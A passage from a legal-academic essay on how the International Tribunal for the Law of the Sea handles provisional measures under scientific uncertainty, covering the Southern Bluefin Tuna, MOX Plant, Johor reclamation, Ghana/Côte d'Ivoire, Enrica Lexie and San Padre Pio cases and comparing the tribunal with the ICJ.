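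An applicant should still not win merely by describing something terrible. If a state had to show only that a catastrophe could not be ruled out, it could ask the court to halt a rival's dam, virus laboratory or particle accelerator for years on the basis of speculation. The plausibility test would not reliably prevent this, since on the weaker reading a state needs only a possible right to be free from serious cross-border harm. The court would have to rely mainly on the requirement of a real risk to separate serious warnings from invented ones, and the ICJ has given little guidance on how to do that when the science is unsettled. ITLOS had to address scientific uncertainty more directly in 1999, in a dispute over tuna fishing.

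## What ITLOS required in the Southern Bluefin Tuna case

In August 1999 ITLOS limited Japan's tuna catch although its judges could not tell whether the stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand had requested the order before the parties had finished forming the Annex VII tribunal that was to decide the merits. The case was an early test of how much evidence of harm a court needs to order provisional measures when the science is unsettled.

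### The quotas and the experiment

Southern bluefin tuna spawn in one area south of Java, grow up off the Australian coast and then spread through the Pacific, Indian and Atlantic oceans, so no state can conserve them alone. According to Hayashi's *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases*, the world catch peaked in 1961 at more than 81,000 tonnes. Japan, Australia and New Zealand agreed on a joint limit of 38,650 tonnes for 1985 and had cut it by 1989 to 11,750 tonnes, of which Japan could take 6,065, Australia 5,265 and New Zealand 420. In 1993 the three states concluded a convention that created a commission to set the limits, with the aim of returning the breeding stock to its 1980 level by 2020.

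The commission could decide only by unanimous vote, and by the late 1990s its members disagreed about the stock. Japan thought it was recovering and wanted a higher limit, while New Zealand wanted a lower one. The commission set no limit for 1998 or 1999. Australia and New Zealand argued that the old quotas still applied, but Japan replied that no state could be subject to a quota it had not agreed to.

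In 1996 the three states accepted that experimental fishing, catching fish to learn more about the stock, might help settle the scientific question. They agreed that any programme should be joint and should not endanger the stock's recovery, but they never agreed on a design. In July and August 1998 Japan ran a pilot programme alone and took 1,464 tonnes on top of its old quota. On 1 June 1999, after more talks had failed, it began the first of three annual programmes.

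Australia and New Zealand started arbitration in July, accusing Japan of breaching Article 64 and Articles 116 to 119 of UNCLOS, which require states to cooperate in conserving migratory fish and the living resources of the high seas. Two weeks later they asked ITLOS to order Japan to stop the experimental fishing immediately and keep to its old quota, minus the experimental catch of both years. They also asked it to order all three states to act consistently with the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures.

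### Two views of the stock

In its request, Australia put the stock at 7 to 15 per cent of its 1960 level and compared it to other fish stocks that had collapsed. The number of breeding fish was well below the 1980 level, which scientists treated as the threshold of safety, and a natural environmental change could cause a further sharp decline at any time. Japan's pilot programme had raised the catch 12.5 per cent above the last agreed limit. The 1999 programme might take up to 2,400 tonnes, raising the catch 20.5 per cent above that limit. Australia feared that too few young fish would survive to replace the adults. It also argued that Japan's conduct made it harder to persuade other fishing states to accept limits.

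Australia added that an order would place little burden on Japan, which could do the experimental fishing later if the arbitrators found it lawful. Australia argued that the delay would not irreparably harm Japan or the tuna.

Japan accepted that the stock was very low, but maintained that it was recovering and that experimental fishing was necessary to find out how far it could recover. Part of the disagreement was about when the fish mature, which Japanese scientists tended to put at eight years and Australian scientists at twelve or later. Fish born in 1989, when the joint limit reached 11,750 tonnes, would already have been breeding by the time of the hearing on the Japanese estimate, but not on the Australian one.

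Japan also denied that any harm would be irreparable. According to ITLOS's *Japan Files Response and Counter Request for Provisional Measures* (1999), Japan argued that stopping the programme in its last few days would save only a few hundred tons of tuna but would irreparably damage its research. Japan compared this saving with an estimated world catch of 16,500 tons a year, and blamed the growth in that catch mainly on states outside the 1993 convention.

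Japan's best argument was that it could make up for the harm by deducting its experimental catch from its future quotas, so the harm did not look irreparable. Australia and New Zealand themselves wanted this deduction, and Japan had offered to make it if it lost the dispute. Henry Burmester, counsel for Australia, replied that Article 290 does not mention irreparable harm, and that fisheries science could never be exact enough to prove it. Nisuke Ando, for Japan, considered the requirement of irreparable harm inseparable from the purpose of provisional measures.

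ITLOS heard more evidence than the ICJ usually does at the provisional measures stage. Australia and New Zealand called John Beddington, a scientist at Imperial College London, and Japan's lawyers cross-examined him. ITLOS issued its order a week after the three-day hearing and four weeks after the request.

### The tribunal's reasoning

ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), the order of 27 August, deals first with the prima facie jurisdiction of the Annex VII tribunal, to which Japan raised three main objections:

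- **The dispute was scientific, not legal.** The judges thought that it also concerned points of law.
- **It belonged under the 1993 convention, which had its own procedure for disputes.** That procedure did not let one state force another into binding arbitration. The judges replied that the 1993 convention did not prevent Australia and New Zealand from relying on UNCLOS or using its procedures.
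- **Australia and New Zealand had not exhausted the possibilities of negotiation.** In the judges' view, a state does not have to continue once it concludes that a settlement is no longer possible.

ITLOS found that the UNCLOS articles "appear to afford a basis" for jurisdiction, which is close to the ICJ's formula. It answered each of Japan's objections in only a sentence or two.

The judges cited both grounds in Article 290: preserving the parties' rights and preventing serious harm to the marine environment. According to Hayashi, no party had raised the second, but the judges treated the conservation of fish and other marine life as part of protecting the environment. Overfishing could therefore count as environmental harm as well as an injury to other fishing states. This probably made the case easier for Australia and New Zealand, because environmental harm need only be serious, and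 the order never uses the word "irreparable".

All three states agreed that the stock was severely depleted, at its lowest level in history, and a cause for serious biological concern. They disagreed about whether Japan's experiment added to the danger and whether earlier conservation measures had begun to work. The judges did not choose between the two scientific cases and said they could not conclusively assess the evidence. They still found that measures were urgently needed to preserve the parties' rights and "avert further deterioration" of the stock, and wrote that the parties should "act with prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to it.

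A promise by the respondent can remove the urgency. On 19 August, Japan's representative promised the judges that the 1999 programme would end by 31 August. But Japan promised nothing about the programmes planned for 2000 and 2001, so the judges did not consider the promise enough.

The order contains no plausibility test by that name, because the ICJ introduced the term ten years later. The judges listed the rights that Australia and New Zealand claimed but did not consider how strong the claims were, except where their finding on jurisdiction touched on it. The two states would probably have passed a plausibility test on either reading. UNCLOS expressly imposes the duty to cooperate, and Japan did not deny that it had fished beyond its last agreed quota without its partners' consent. The order is therefore a poor guide to how ITLOS would treat a doubtful right, though it is much more useful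 on how the tribunal treats doubtful evidence of harm.

Even there, the judges explained their reasoning badly. Hayashi found it hard to follow because the order lists considerations without showing how they connect. The obvious excuse is lack of time. Shearer (1999), whom Australia and New Zealand had jointly chosen as their judge for the case, kept his remarks short in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Shearer* because of the "extreme time pressure" on the tribunal. He also noted that some of his reasons for supporting the measures did not appear in the order.

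### The measures

The judges prescribed six measures and required each state to report on its compliance by 6 October.

| What Australia, Japan and New Zealand had to do | Votes |
|---|---|
| Take no action that might aggravate or extend the dispute | 20–2 |
| Take no action that might prejudice the carrying out of the arbitrators' decision | 20–2 |
| Keep yearly catches within the last agreed quotas (Japan 6,065 tonnes, Australia 5,265, New Zealand 420), taking account of the 1999 experimental catch | 18–4 |
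| Do no experimental fishing unless the others agree or the catch counts against the quota | 20–2 |
| Resume negotiations without delay | 21–1 |
| Make further efforts to reach agreement with other states and entities that fish for the tuna | 20–2 |

The first four measures use "shall", while the last two use "should". Judge Budislav Vukas voted against all six. Judge Gudmundur Eiriksson, the other dissenter, opposed only the first two and supported the limits on fishing.

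Australia and New Zealand did not get everything they wanted. The tribunal let Japan continue its experiments within its quota, did not make it give back the 1,464 tonnes from 1998, and left out the requested measure on the precautionary principle. If the tribunal decided to act, Japan wanted it to order the states to resume negotiations. The tribunal told all three states to do so, but without the six-month deadline and the referral to independent scientists that Japan had proposed.

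The judges sensibly used the last agreed quotas instead of working out how much fishing was safe, since they could not judge between the experts. But the old limit of 11,750 tonnes a year was a political compromise, and nobody had shown that the stock could withstand that much fishing. The order also could not bind states outside the case, although the judges noted that catches by states outside the 1993 convention had grown considerably since 1996.

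### Was it urgent?

The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vukas* accepted that the arbitrators would prima facie have jurisdiction but saw no urgency. Japan's 1999 programme was going to end four days after the order anyway, so stopping it would save perhaps a hundred tonnes of tuna. Vukas expected the parties to finish forming the Annex VII tribunal before the end of the year, after which they could ask it for any measures they needed. The evidence did not convince him that the next few months would decide whether the tuna survived.

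He was even more struck that none of the fishing states, including Australia and New Zealand, planned to reduce its regular catch for the rest of 1999. He doubted that they were as worried about the stock as they said.

Vukas was right about the four days, but the limit on Japan's total catch mattered more. According to Australia, Japan intended to keep fishing commercially until December and take its full quota without deducting the experimental catch. If that catch counted, Japan would reach its limit by September. An order from the arbitrators at the end of the year would have come too late to prevent the excess catch. Japan could still have accepted a smaller quota in 2000 to make up for it, so Vukas's view that the matter could wait is defensible unless the stock was close to collapse.

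Treves voted for the order but agreed with much of this in *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves*. He thought ITLOS should not act under Article 290(5) if the arbitrators could order the same measure later without harm to the rights in dispute. He also considered a collapse of the stock in the next few months "uncertain and unlikely". He thought the measures were urgent because a trend towards collapse had to be stopped. In his view, each step in the decline could count as serious harm "because of its cumulative effect", even if no single season's catch would be decisive.

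This is a more realistic account of how fisheries fail than one that recognizes harm only in the final season. But on its own it is too broad, because the regular catch of all three states also contributed to any decline and so could also count as serious harm. Smaller catches can also later reverse a slow decline, as long as the stock has not fallen too low to recover, and nobody before the tribunal knew how low that was.

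Treves used precaution to address this gap. Because scientists disagreed about whether the stock had recently improved, he thought the judges had to assess urgency "in the light of prudence and caution". In his view, the case met the urgency requirement only on that approach, and he regretted that the order did not say so. The tribunal applied prudence and caution to the parties' future conduct, but not to its own decision about whether to act.

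### Precaution without the name

Japan had argued that the precautionary principle was not a rule of customary law, and the judges avoided the question. Judge Treves understood their reluctance and thought they did not need to settle the question. He considered precaution inherent in provisional measures, because their purpose is to keep the facts from changing before a tribunal decides the merits. He pointed out that the Italian, Portuguese and Spanish names for such measures all refer to caution.

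Treves found further support in a 1995 UN agreement on migratory fish stocks, under which states may not use a lack of adequate scientific information to justify postponing conservation measures. The agreement was not yet in force, and the three states had signed but not ratified it. He used it only as evidence of how the law was developing.

Judge Edward Laing went further in *Separate Opinion of Judge Laing*, where he saw the case as raising the question of how a court can handle scientific uncertainty. In passages that Hayashi quotes, Laing found it "evident" that the tribunal had adopted the precautionary approach, and he rejected irreparability as too grave a standard for the wide range of cases likely to come before ITLOS.

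Hayashi disagreed, and thought it clear that the tribunal had not applied a precautionary approach, because it neither ordered Japan to stop its experimental fishing at once nor prohibited further fishing of that kind. He preferred Shearer's more modest description of the measures as based on considerations derived from such an approach. Hayashi had signed a legal memorandum that Japan submitted in the case, so he was not neutral, but he was right that the judges never adopted the precautionary principle as law.

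But his test is too strict, because a precautionary court can reasonably limit a potentially dangerous activity without prohibiting it entirely. A better test is whether the judges would have reached the same result if they had required proof that Japan's extra catch was endangering the stock. They almost certainly would not have, because they admitted that they could not conclusively assess the evidence. The order therefore applied precaution in substance.

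The judges applied precaution only to uncertainty about the direction of the stock's trend and the effect of the extra catch. Japan agreed that the tuna were in trouble, and it was clear how fishing could make things worse, because it removes fish from the stock. An applicant could rely on the order less confidently if the existence of the hazard were itself in dispute.

Schiffman (2005) describes the case as a rare judicial pronouncement on precaution in marine conservation and credits it with "reasoned judicial guidance". That description fits the separate opinions but overstates the order, which gives few reasons. Most of what lawyers can learn from the case about precaution comes from the opinions of Treves and Laing, who each wrote only for themselves.

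### The award of August 2000

The arbitrators held a hearing on jurisdiction in Washington in May 2000 and decided on 4 August that they had none, according to Scoop's *Southern Blue Fin Tuna Case*. They therefore did not rule on the scientific dispute, and they revoked the provisional measures.

The arbitrators' reasoning resembled an argument Japan had made in Hamburg. They agreed with ITLOS that the dispute arose under UNCLOS as well as under the 1993 convention. But UNCLOS lets states agree on a different way to settle their disputes and exclude its compulsory procedures. The 1993 convention provided for a dispute to go to a court or arbitration only with the consent of every party to it. By four votes to one, the arbitrators read this as excluding compulsory arbitration, even though the convention did not expressly say so. The dissenter was Sir Kenneth Keith, whom Australia and New Zealand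 had appointed.

The order had by then bound Japan for just over eleven months, although the arbitrators had no power to decide the underlying claim. Japan could not fish beyond its quota under its experimental programme, and it had to count its 1999 experimental catch against its commercial fishing. The order made no provision for compensating Japan if the case failed.

ITLOS had only to decide whether jurisdiction appeared to exist, and Keith's dissent suggests that the point was at least arguable, so the finding of prima facie jurisdiction was not necessarily careless. Still, this was a question of law that did not depend on uncertain science. Hayashi, writing before the award, thought that the judges could have given some reasons for their view of how the two conventions related to each other. A fuller analysis might not have changed the result, but it would have shown Japan that the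 tribunal had taken its main objection seriously before restricting its fishing.

The measures placed a moderate burden on Japan because it mostly lost time. If the stock was recovering, the tuna Japan left in the sea would still be there to catch later, and the experiments could resume. If the stock was still declining, the extra fishing would have pushed it closer to collapse. This difference, which Australia noted in its request, is the best justification for acting on inconclusive evidence. The justification would be much weaker if waiting had destroyed what Japan was trying to do. Japan claimed that an interruption would irreparably damage its research, but neither ITLOS nor the arbitrators tested that claim.

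The arbitrators did not decide the merits, so the case also leaves open whether the judges were right in 1999 to worry about Japan's extra catch. It shows only that they acted on a mistaken prediction about jurisdiction.

The order seems to have helped the negotiations more than the lawsuit. The arbitrators wrote that it had suspended Japan's unilateral programme and affected the parties' outlook and conduct, and they warned that revoking it did not entitle anyone to disregard its effects. The three states settled the dispute in May 2001. It is hard to say how much ITLOS contributed to the settlement, because the award also gave Australia and New Zealand a strong reason to negotiate, since they could no longer make Japan arbitrate under UNCLOS.

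## How the ITLOS test developed after 1999

In the four years after the Southern Bluefin Tuna order, ITLOS refused requests by Ireland and Malaysia to stop projects they feared would cause pollution. The order had given them reason to hope that scientific uncertainty would be enough, but ITLOS only required their opponents to share information and assess the risks. From 2015, it also required applicants to show that the rights they claimed were plausible, a condition it adopted from the ICJ.

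### Ireland and the MOX plant

In October 2001 the United Kingdom authorised a new plant at Sellafield, a nuclear site on the Irish Sea. According to ITLOS's *Order in the MOX Plant Case* (2001), the plant was to turn spent nuclear fuel into a new fuel called mixed oxide, or MOX. Ireland feared that the plant would add to the radioactive pollution of the sea, and that ships carrying nuclear material to and from it might have accidents or be attacked. Ireland started arbitration under UNCLOS, and in November it asked ITLOS to stop the plant from opening, which was planned for around 20 December.

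Ireland argued that opening the plant was itself an irreversible step, because plutonium would permanently contaminate the equipment. It also argued that the precautionary principle required the United Kingdom to show that the plant would do no harm. The United Kingdom replied that the risk was tiny and that Ireland had no evidence of serious damage.

On 3 December 2001, ITLOS declined to stop the MOX plant from opening. The judges considered only whether Ireland needed an order in the short period before the arbitrators could act, and found that it did not. The United Kingdom had assured them that opening the plant would cause no additional sea transports of radioactive material, and that no MOX fuel would leave the plant before the summer of 2002. The judges placed these assurances on record. Ireland would be able to seek an order from the arbitrators by that summer.

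The assurances covered the ships but not the plant, which was due to open 17 days after the order. If the irreversible step has to be imminent, Ireland easily met that condition. But a contaminated building at Sellafield does not in itself injure Ireland, and Ireland had little evidence that the first few months of operation would seriously pollute the sea. That is probably why it lost, though the judges never explained their decision in those terms.

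Judge Rüdiger Wolfrum discussed precaution more openly in a separate opinion. He warned that if the precautionary principle worked as Ireland wanted, provisional measures would become automatic whenever an applicant argued with some plausibility that its rights or the sea were at risk. He thought this could not be right, because a court must also consider the respondent's rights. Alberto Székely, the judge Ireland had chosen, thought the uncertainty should have made the tribunal more receptive to Ireland's request.

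Wolfrum's warning is sound, but the evidence better explains why the tuna case was decided differently. Japan had accepted that the tuna stock was depleted, whereas Ireland and the United Kingdom disagreed about whether there was a serious danger.

Ireland still obtained an order for cooperation. The judges called the duty to cooperate a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution, and held that it creates rights that Article 290 can protect. They said that "prudence and caution", the phrase from the tuna order, required the two states to exchange information about the plant's risks. They unanimously ordered both states to consult at once, share further information about the possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks and devise measures against pollution.

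In 1999 the tribunal had invoked prudence and caution to limit Japan's catch, but in 2001 it invoked them to order talks. Judges can easily agree on such an order because it demands little of the respondent, but it would not have helped Ireland if the plant had been as dangerous as Ireland feared. In 2003 the arbitrators kept the measures in place but suspended the case over doubts about European Union law. Three years later the European Court of Justice held that Ireland should not have taken the dispute outside the Union's own courts, and the arbitration ended without a ruling on the merits, including on whether the plant was dangerous.

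### Malaysia, Singapore and the group of experts

Singapore was extending its land into the Straits of Johor, the narrow water between it and Malaysia, at Tuas in the west and around the island of Pulau Tekong in the east. Malaysia complained that the works were changing the currents, damaging the marine environment and obstructing shipping. It started arbitration in July 2003, and in September it asked ITLOS to order Singapore to suspend the works, give Malaysia information about them and let it comment.

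ITLOS gave its order on 8 October, one day before the parties expected to complete the Annex VII tribunal. Singapore had argued that ITLOS had no urgent gap left to fill. The judges answered that nothing in Article 290 confines their measures to the period before the arbitrators take office. The relevant date is when the arbitrators will be able to change the order, and a newly formed panel may need months before it can do that. This reading makes urgency somewhat easier to show than the MOX order had suggested.

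The judges could not rule out that the reclamation works would harm the marine environment, and they found that Malaysia and Singapore had not cooperated enough to assess the effects. According to ITLOS (2003), prudence and caution therefore required the two states to set up mechanisms for exchanging information and assessing the effects of the works. The judges unanimously ordered them to establish a group of independent experts, on terms of reference that the two governments would agree. The group had a year to determine the effects of the reclamation and propose ways of dealing with any harm. It also had to report early on Area D, a section at Pulau Tekong where the works were the most pressing concern.

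In the meantime, the order required Singapore to avoid reclaiming land in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment, "taking especially into account the reports" of the experts. Without those reports, the instruction would have been nearly useless, because the two governments disagreed about which works were harmful. The experts were supposed to identify them. This allowed the judges to impose a limit without setting it themselves, whereas in 1999 they had resorted to old fishing quotas.

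Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was pleased with the decision and stressed in *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement by the International Tribunal* that the tribunal had not stopped the works at either site. The tribunal had also found no basis for measures on Malaysia's territorial claim to Point 20, a patch of sea near Tuas. The ministry pointed out that Singapore had already agreed to a joint study after a meeting in August.

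The case is limited as evidence because both governments wanted the expert group, and Singapore had promised to take no irreversible step on the stone wall around Area D until the study was complete. Without that promise, Singapore could have finished the disputed section while the experts were still measuring currents. The arrangement worked well, and the experts reported in late 2004. The two states settled the dispute in April 2005, with Singapore agreeing to change its planned shoreline for Area D.

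### Drilling for oil off Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire

Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire disagreed about where their maritime boundary ran, and Ghana had allowed companies to develop oil fields in the area both claimed. Ghana began an Annex VII arbitration in 2014, but the two states agreed to transfer the case to a five-judge special chamber of ITLOS. Because the chamber would decide the merits itself, the ordinary rule in Article 290(1) applied. Côte d'Ivoire asked the chamber to suspend all of Ghana's oil exploration and production in the disputed area.

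*Introductory Note*, a scholarly summary of the tribunal's work in 2015, notes that the order of 25 April that year was the first in which ITLOS judges required plausible rights. One of the five judges in the chamber was Ronny Abraham, chosen by Côte d'Ivoire, whose opinion in the pulp mills case had first proposed a review of this kind at the ICJ. The chamber wrote that it had only to satisfy itself that the rights Côte d'Ivoire claimed were at least plausible, and did not have to concern itself with the parties' competing claims. It found that Côte d'Ivoire had presented enough material to show this.

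Thomas Mensah, the judge Ghana had chosen, wrote a separate opinion, which the Ghanaian news site Graphic Online reproduced. He doubted that Côte d'Ivoire's claim had "serious prospects of success on the merits", but agreed that it was plausible and accepted that no other test of the claim applied at this stage. In Mensah's view, a judge can expect an applicant to lose and still find its rights plausible. This view is further from the American standard of likely success than anything Owada had written.

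The chamber decided how much relief to give Côte d'Ivoire by considering the harm that drilling or suspending it could cause, not by plausibility. It thought that drilling caused irreparable prejudice because it permanently changes the seabed and the rock below, and money cannot restore them. But it distinguished new wells from those Ghana had already drilled. Suspending work on the existing wells could cost Ghana and its oil companies a great deal of money, and idle equipment deteriorates and may leak. According to ITLOS (2015), the chamber concluded that a full suspension would prejudice the rights Ghana claimed, place an "undue burden" on it and possibly harm the marine environment.

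The chamber therefore ordered Ghana to ensure that no new drilling took place in the disputed area and to monitor continuing work strictly, but it let that work go on. Kosmos Energy, an American oil company with a stake in a large project there, told investors that the tribunal had rejected the request to suspend continuing operations, Modern Ghana reported.

The chamber also ordered Ghana to prevent anyone from using unpublished exploration data to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment. The ICJ had refused Greece similar protection for information about the seabed in 1976. Côte d'Ivoire argued that Ghana's operations threatened the sea, but the chamber found its evidence insufficient to show an imminent risk of serious harm. The chamber instead treated protecting the marine environment as a reason not to halt the operations.

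Mensah defended the balance between the two states. In his opinion, published by ITLOS as *Delimitation Ghana/Côte d’Ivoire* (2015), he relied on a 1996 ICJ order to argue that measures must preserve whatever rights the court may later find belong to either party. An order that ruined Ghana's investment would have protected only Côte d'Ivoire. But this approach rewards speed. A state that drills before its neighbour goes to court can point to the cost and danger of stopping, and that argument grows stronger the more it has built, so Côte d'Ivoire would have done better to apply before the first well was drilled.

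In its judgment of 23 September 2017, the chamber drew the boundary close to where Ghana wanted it and found that Ghana had not violated Côte d'Ivoire's rights. Ghana had been unable to drill new wells for 29 months in waters that turned out to be mostly its own. A full suspension would have done Ghana much more damage, so the judgment supports the chamber's caution in 2015.

### Plausibility in three disputes about arrests

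In 2012 two Italian marines guarding an oil tanker, the *Enrica Lexie*, allegedly shot and killed two Indian fishermen off the coast of Kerala. India prosecuted the marines. Italy argued that they were immune and that only the flag state, the state where a ship is registered, could prosecute them. In 2015 Italy asked ITLOS to stop the Indian proceedings and let both men stay in Italy until arbitrators had decided the case.

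In the *“Enrica Lexie” Incident*, India and Italy both claimed jurisdiction over marines accused of killing Indian citizens. In its order of 24 August 2015, ITLOS tested the rights of both states and found them all plausible, although the two states could not both be right about jurisdiction. Like the ICJ's treatment of Isla Portillos, this finding makes sense only if "plausible" means something less than "probable".

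Because both sides had plausible rights, the judges rejected Italy's two requests, which would not have preserved those rights equally. Instead, they used their power to prescribe different measures and ordered both states to suspend all court proceedings over the incident and start no new ones. They refused to decide where the marines should live because that touched on the merits. The vote was 15 to six, according to ITLOS's press release *The “Enrica Lexie” Incident* (2015).

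The "Enrica Lexie" order is weakest on urgency. The judges stated the ICJ's formula, a "real and imminent risk" of irreparable prejudice, which ITLOS had already used in 2010. But India's Supreme Court had stayed its proceedings, and India saw no prospect of a trial before the arbitrators took office. The judges recorded this and still found that continuing or starting proceedings by either state would prejudice the other's rights. *Provisional Measures in the “Enrica Lexie” Case*, a journal article, notes that they made no express finding on urgency separate from their finding of prejudice. The arbitrators' 2020 award held that the marines were immune from Indian prosecution, but that Italy had violated India's freedom of navigation and owed it compensation.

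In Ukraine's case against Russia, plausibility was easier to establish than jurisdiction. In November 2018 the Russian coast guard fired on three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, arrested them and detained the 24 servicemen on board. The immunity of warships is one of the clearest rules in the law of the sea. But both states had excluded disputes about "military activities" from compulsory procedures under UNCLOS, and Russia argued that this dispute was one of them.

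ITLOS wrote that it had to assess objectively whether the activities were military, and that neither the type of ship nor the parties' labels could settle the question. It saw the dispute as being about the rules of passage through the strait. The Ukrainian vessels had given up trying to pass and turned away before the Russian coast guard chased them and opened fire, and Russia had then charged the crews with crossing its border illegally. This looked more like policing than combat. The tribunal found Ukraine's rights plausible and the risk to them real and imminent, as ASIL reported, and in *Case Concerning the Detention of Three Ukrainian Naval Vessels* (2019) it ordered Russia to release the ships and the men. Only the Russian judge voted against, according to KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group. In 2022 the arbitrators partly disagreed, holding that the events leading to the arrest were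 military activities, which they had no power to judge, but that the detention afterwards was not.

The fullest argument about what plausibility means at ITLOS came in the *San Padre Pio* case, six weeks after the Ukrainian order. Nigeria's navy had arrested the *San Padre Pio*, a Swiss tanker, for bunkering (supplying fuel at sea) in connection with Nigerian oil production. The arrest took place about 32 nautical miles off Nigeria's coast, in its exclusive economic zone, where a coastal state controls the natural resources but other states keep their freedom of navigation.

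In ITLOS's *M/T "San Padre Pio"* (2019), Switzerland borrowed Judge Greenwood's 2011 formula almost word for word, saying that it had to offer "something more than assertion but less than proof". Nigeria proposed a stricter reading, under which a right was plausible only if it was "applicable to the factual situation at hand", though it did not ask the judges to examine the facts behind the merits. It argued that freedom of navigation did not apply in this case because UNCLOS let a coastal state enforce its laws on resources and pollution.

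This was a good test case because nobody denied that freedom of navigation exists. If legal plausibility alone were enough, Switzerland would have succeeded by citing the treaty. The judges set out both positions on bunkering and then found, "taking into account the legal arguments made by the Parties and evidence available", that Switzerland's rights to free navigation and to jurisdiction over its own ship appeared plausible. They therefore considered whether the rights applied to the facts, as Nigeria wanted, but did not say how much evidence they needed or why Nigeria's argument failed.

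The judges were more careful with Switzerland's third claim, which concerned the crew's rights under treaties on labour and civil liberties. They left open whether it was plausible, because deciding would have required them to examine legal and factual issues that the parties had not fully addressed. An applicant relying on a new or unusual right therefore needs to argue it properly at the hearing, since the judges can leave that right out even when the rest of the request succeeds.

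The judges found the situation urgent because the tanker had been detained for well over a year and armed attackers had boarded it in April 2019. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *Court orders Switzerland to post $14 million bond over bunkering case*, the tribunal required Switzerland to post a $14 million bond for the release and make a binding promise to send the accused back if they had to face trial. It refused to suspend the prosecutions, and a lawyer for the Nigerian navy presented the order as a victory for Nigeria. In December 2019 the two states moved the case from arbitration to ITLOS, but they settled it before any judgment on the merits and agreed that the order would lapse (ITLOS, 2021).

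The tribunal has not treated every detained ship in this way. In the Zheng He case of 2024, Luxembourg wanted Mexico to release a dredger held at the port of Tampico, and the judges found that the circumstances did not require provisional measures.

### How the two courts compare

| Condition | ICJ | ITLOS |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Required since 2009; the judges sometimes ask for evidence of a breach, and have refused claims without it | Required since 2015; the judges look briefly at the legal arguments and the available evidence |
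| Kind of harm | Irreparable prejudice to the rights in dispute | The same, or serious harm to the marine environment |
| Time horizon | Until the final judgment | Until the final decision if ITLOS hears the whole case; otherwise until the arbitrators can change the order |
| Other measures | The judges may choose different ones, and may act without a request | The judges may choose different ones, but only after a party's request |
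| Experts | States can call them but rarely do at this stage | States can call them, and the judges have ordered a joint expert study |

ITLOS looks a little more generous than the ICJ on plausibility. None of its orders from 2015 to 2019 rejected a claim as implausible, whereas the ICJ rejected Ukraine's claim about terrorism financing on that ground. But the ITLOS cases were easier, because rights over the seabed or a ship do not depend on what anyone intended, and the ICJ has asked for the most evidence when a claim depends on intent.

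ITLOS has also moved closer to the ICJ on harm. Judge Laing had rejected irreparability as too strict a standard for ITLOS, but the tribunal now applies it whenever a state seeks to protect its own rights. Serious harm to the marine environment remains a separate ground, which should help an applicant who cannot show irreparable harm. It has helped less than the treaty's wording suggests, since neither Ireland nor Côte d'Ivoire had enough evidence to stop an activity on that ground.

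The shorter time horizon mainly affects applicants trying to prevent future harm, so the rule favours those whose harm has already begun. Nigeria argued that the shorter horizon makes measures under Article 290(5) "even more exceptional" than ordinary ones, because a few months rarely make a difference. They do make a difference to a detained crew, since every day is a further loss, and ITLOS has readily found urgency in such cases. But a nuclear plant whose pollution might build up over decades will cause almost no measurable harm before the arbitrators take over the case.

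Experts could reduce this disadvantage by estimating future harm that lawyers only assert. Article 289 of UNCLOS allows a court to have at least two scientific experts sit with the judges, without a vote. ITLOS did not use that power in the tuna, MOX or reclamation cases. The group it set up in 2003 advised the two governments after the order, so it could influence how Singapore built but not the judges' decision on whether to stop the works.

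## What the courts order, for how long, and whether states obey

An applicant that meets every condition still can't be sure which measures it will get, because the judges at both courts choose them. Some measures place almost no burden on the respondent, while others make it give up what the case is about, perhaps for years.

| Measure | Example | What a respondent loses if it turns out to be innocent |
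|---|---|---|
| Report to the court | Myanmar, 2020 | Officials' time |
| Preserve evidence | Myanmar, 2020 | Little, unless the evidence lies on land it wants to use |
| Avoid aggravating the dispute | Russia and Ukraine, 2017 and 2022 | Hard to predict, because the wording is so open |
| Co-operate | Ireland and the United Kingdom, 2001 | Time, and some control over information |
| Limit an activity | Japan's tuna fishing, 1999 | Part of the activity |
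| Stop an activity | France's nuclear tests, 1973 | All of it until the judgment |

Courts do not order the milder measures automatically. Cecily Rose, an international lawyer at Leiden University, said in *UN court's emergency measures in Rohingya case* that the duty to preserve evidence was "not a typical provisional measure", and thought The Gambia had persuasive evidence that some evidence had already been lost. The Gambia's request, which the International Court of Justice (2020) reproduced in its order, was much more specific than the measure granted. It asked the court to forbid Myanmar to remove victims' remains or alter the places where the alleged acts had happened, but the judges required only "effective measures" to preserve evidence.

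The ICJ also refused The Gambia's request for an order that neither state aggravate the dispute, calling it unnecessary. UK Human Rights Blog's *Seeing through Myanmar's fog* (2020) objected that the court had ordered such a measure in Bosnia's case and did not explain the change. In 2007 the court had declined to order this measure by itself for Uruguay, because in earlier cases it had always ordered it alongside more specific ones.

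### Does a stronger measure need a stronger case?

English judges have traditionally wanted a "high degree of assurance" that the applicant is right before they order a defendant to take a positive step. Neither the ICJ nor ITLOS has adopted such a rule. They assess the plausibility of the rights and the risk of harm once, then decide which measures fit.

The closest thing to such a rule limits what an applicant may ask for, however strong its case. In 1927 the ICJ's predecessor refused a German request for an advance on the compensation it claimed from Poland, because granting it would have been an interim judgment on part of the claim. But the ICJ has not applied the limit strictly. In 1979 it ordered Iran to release the American hostages and return the embassy in Tehran, which was most of what the United States wanted from the final judgment.

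Judge Abraham argued in 2006 that a binding order restricts the respondent's freedom. This suggests a sliding scale, with a stricter test for an order to stop an activity than for an order to report, because an order to stop restricts that freedom more. Judge Bhandari prefers one fairly demanding test for every request. According to Beamguard, who supports this single test, the treaty must provide the right claimed, and a violation must be plausible on the facts.

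Judges with doubts tend to order weaker measures rather than raise the plausibility threshold. The ITLOS chamber found Côte d'Ivoire's rights plausible but let Ghana keep working its existing wells, and in January 2024 the ICJ found rights plausible in the Gaza case without ordering Israel to suspend its operation. This probably makes a low threshold easier for judges to accept, since they would presumably set a much higher one if every finding of plausibility led to a complete stop. The ICJ's March 2022 order against Russia doesn't fit this pattern, because it was among the court's most demanding even though the right it protected was one of the most doubtful the court has called plausible.

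### The order to suspend the war in Ukraine

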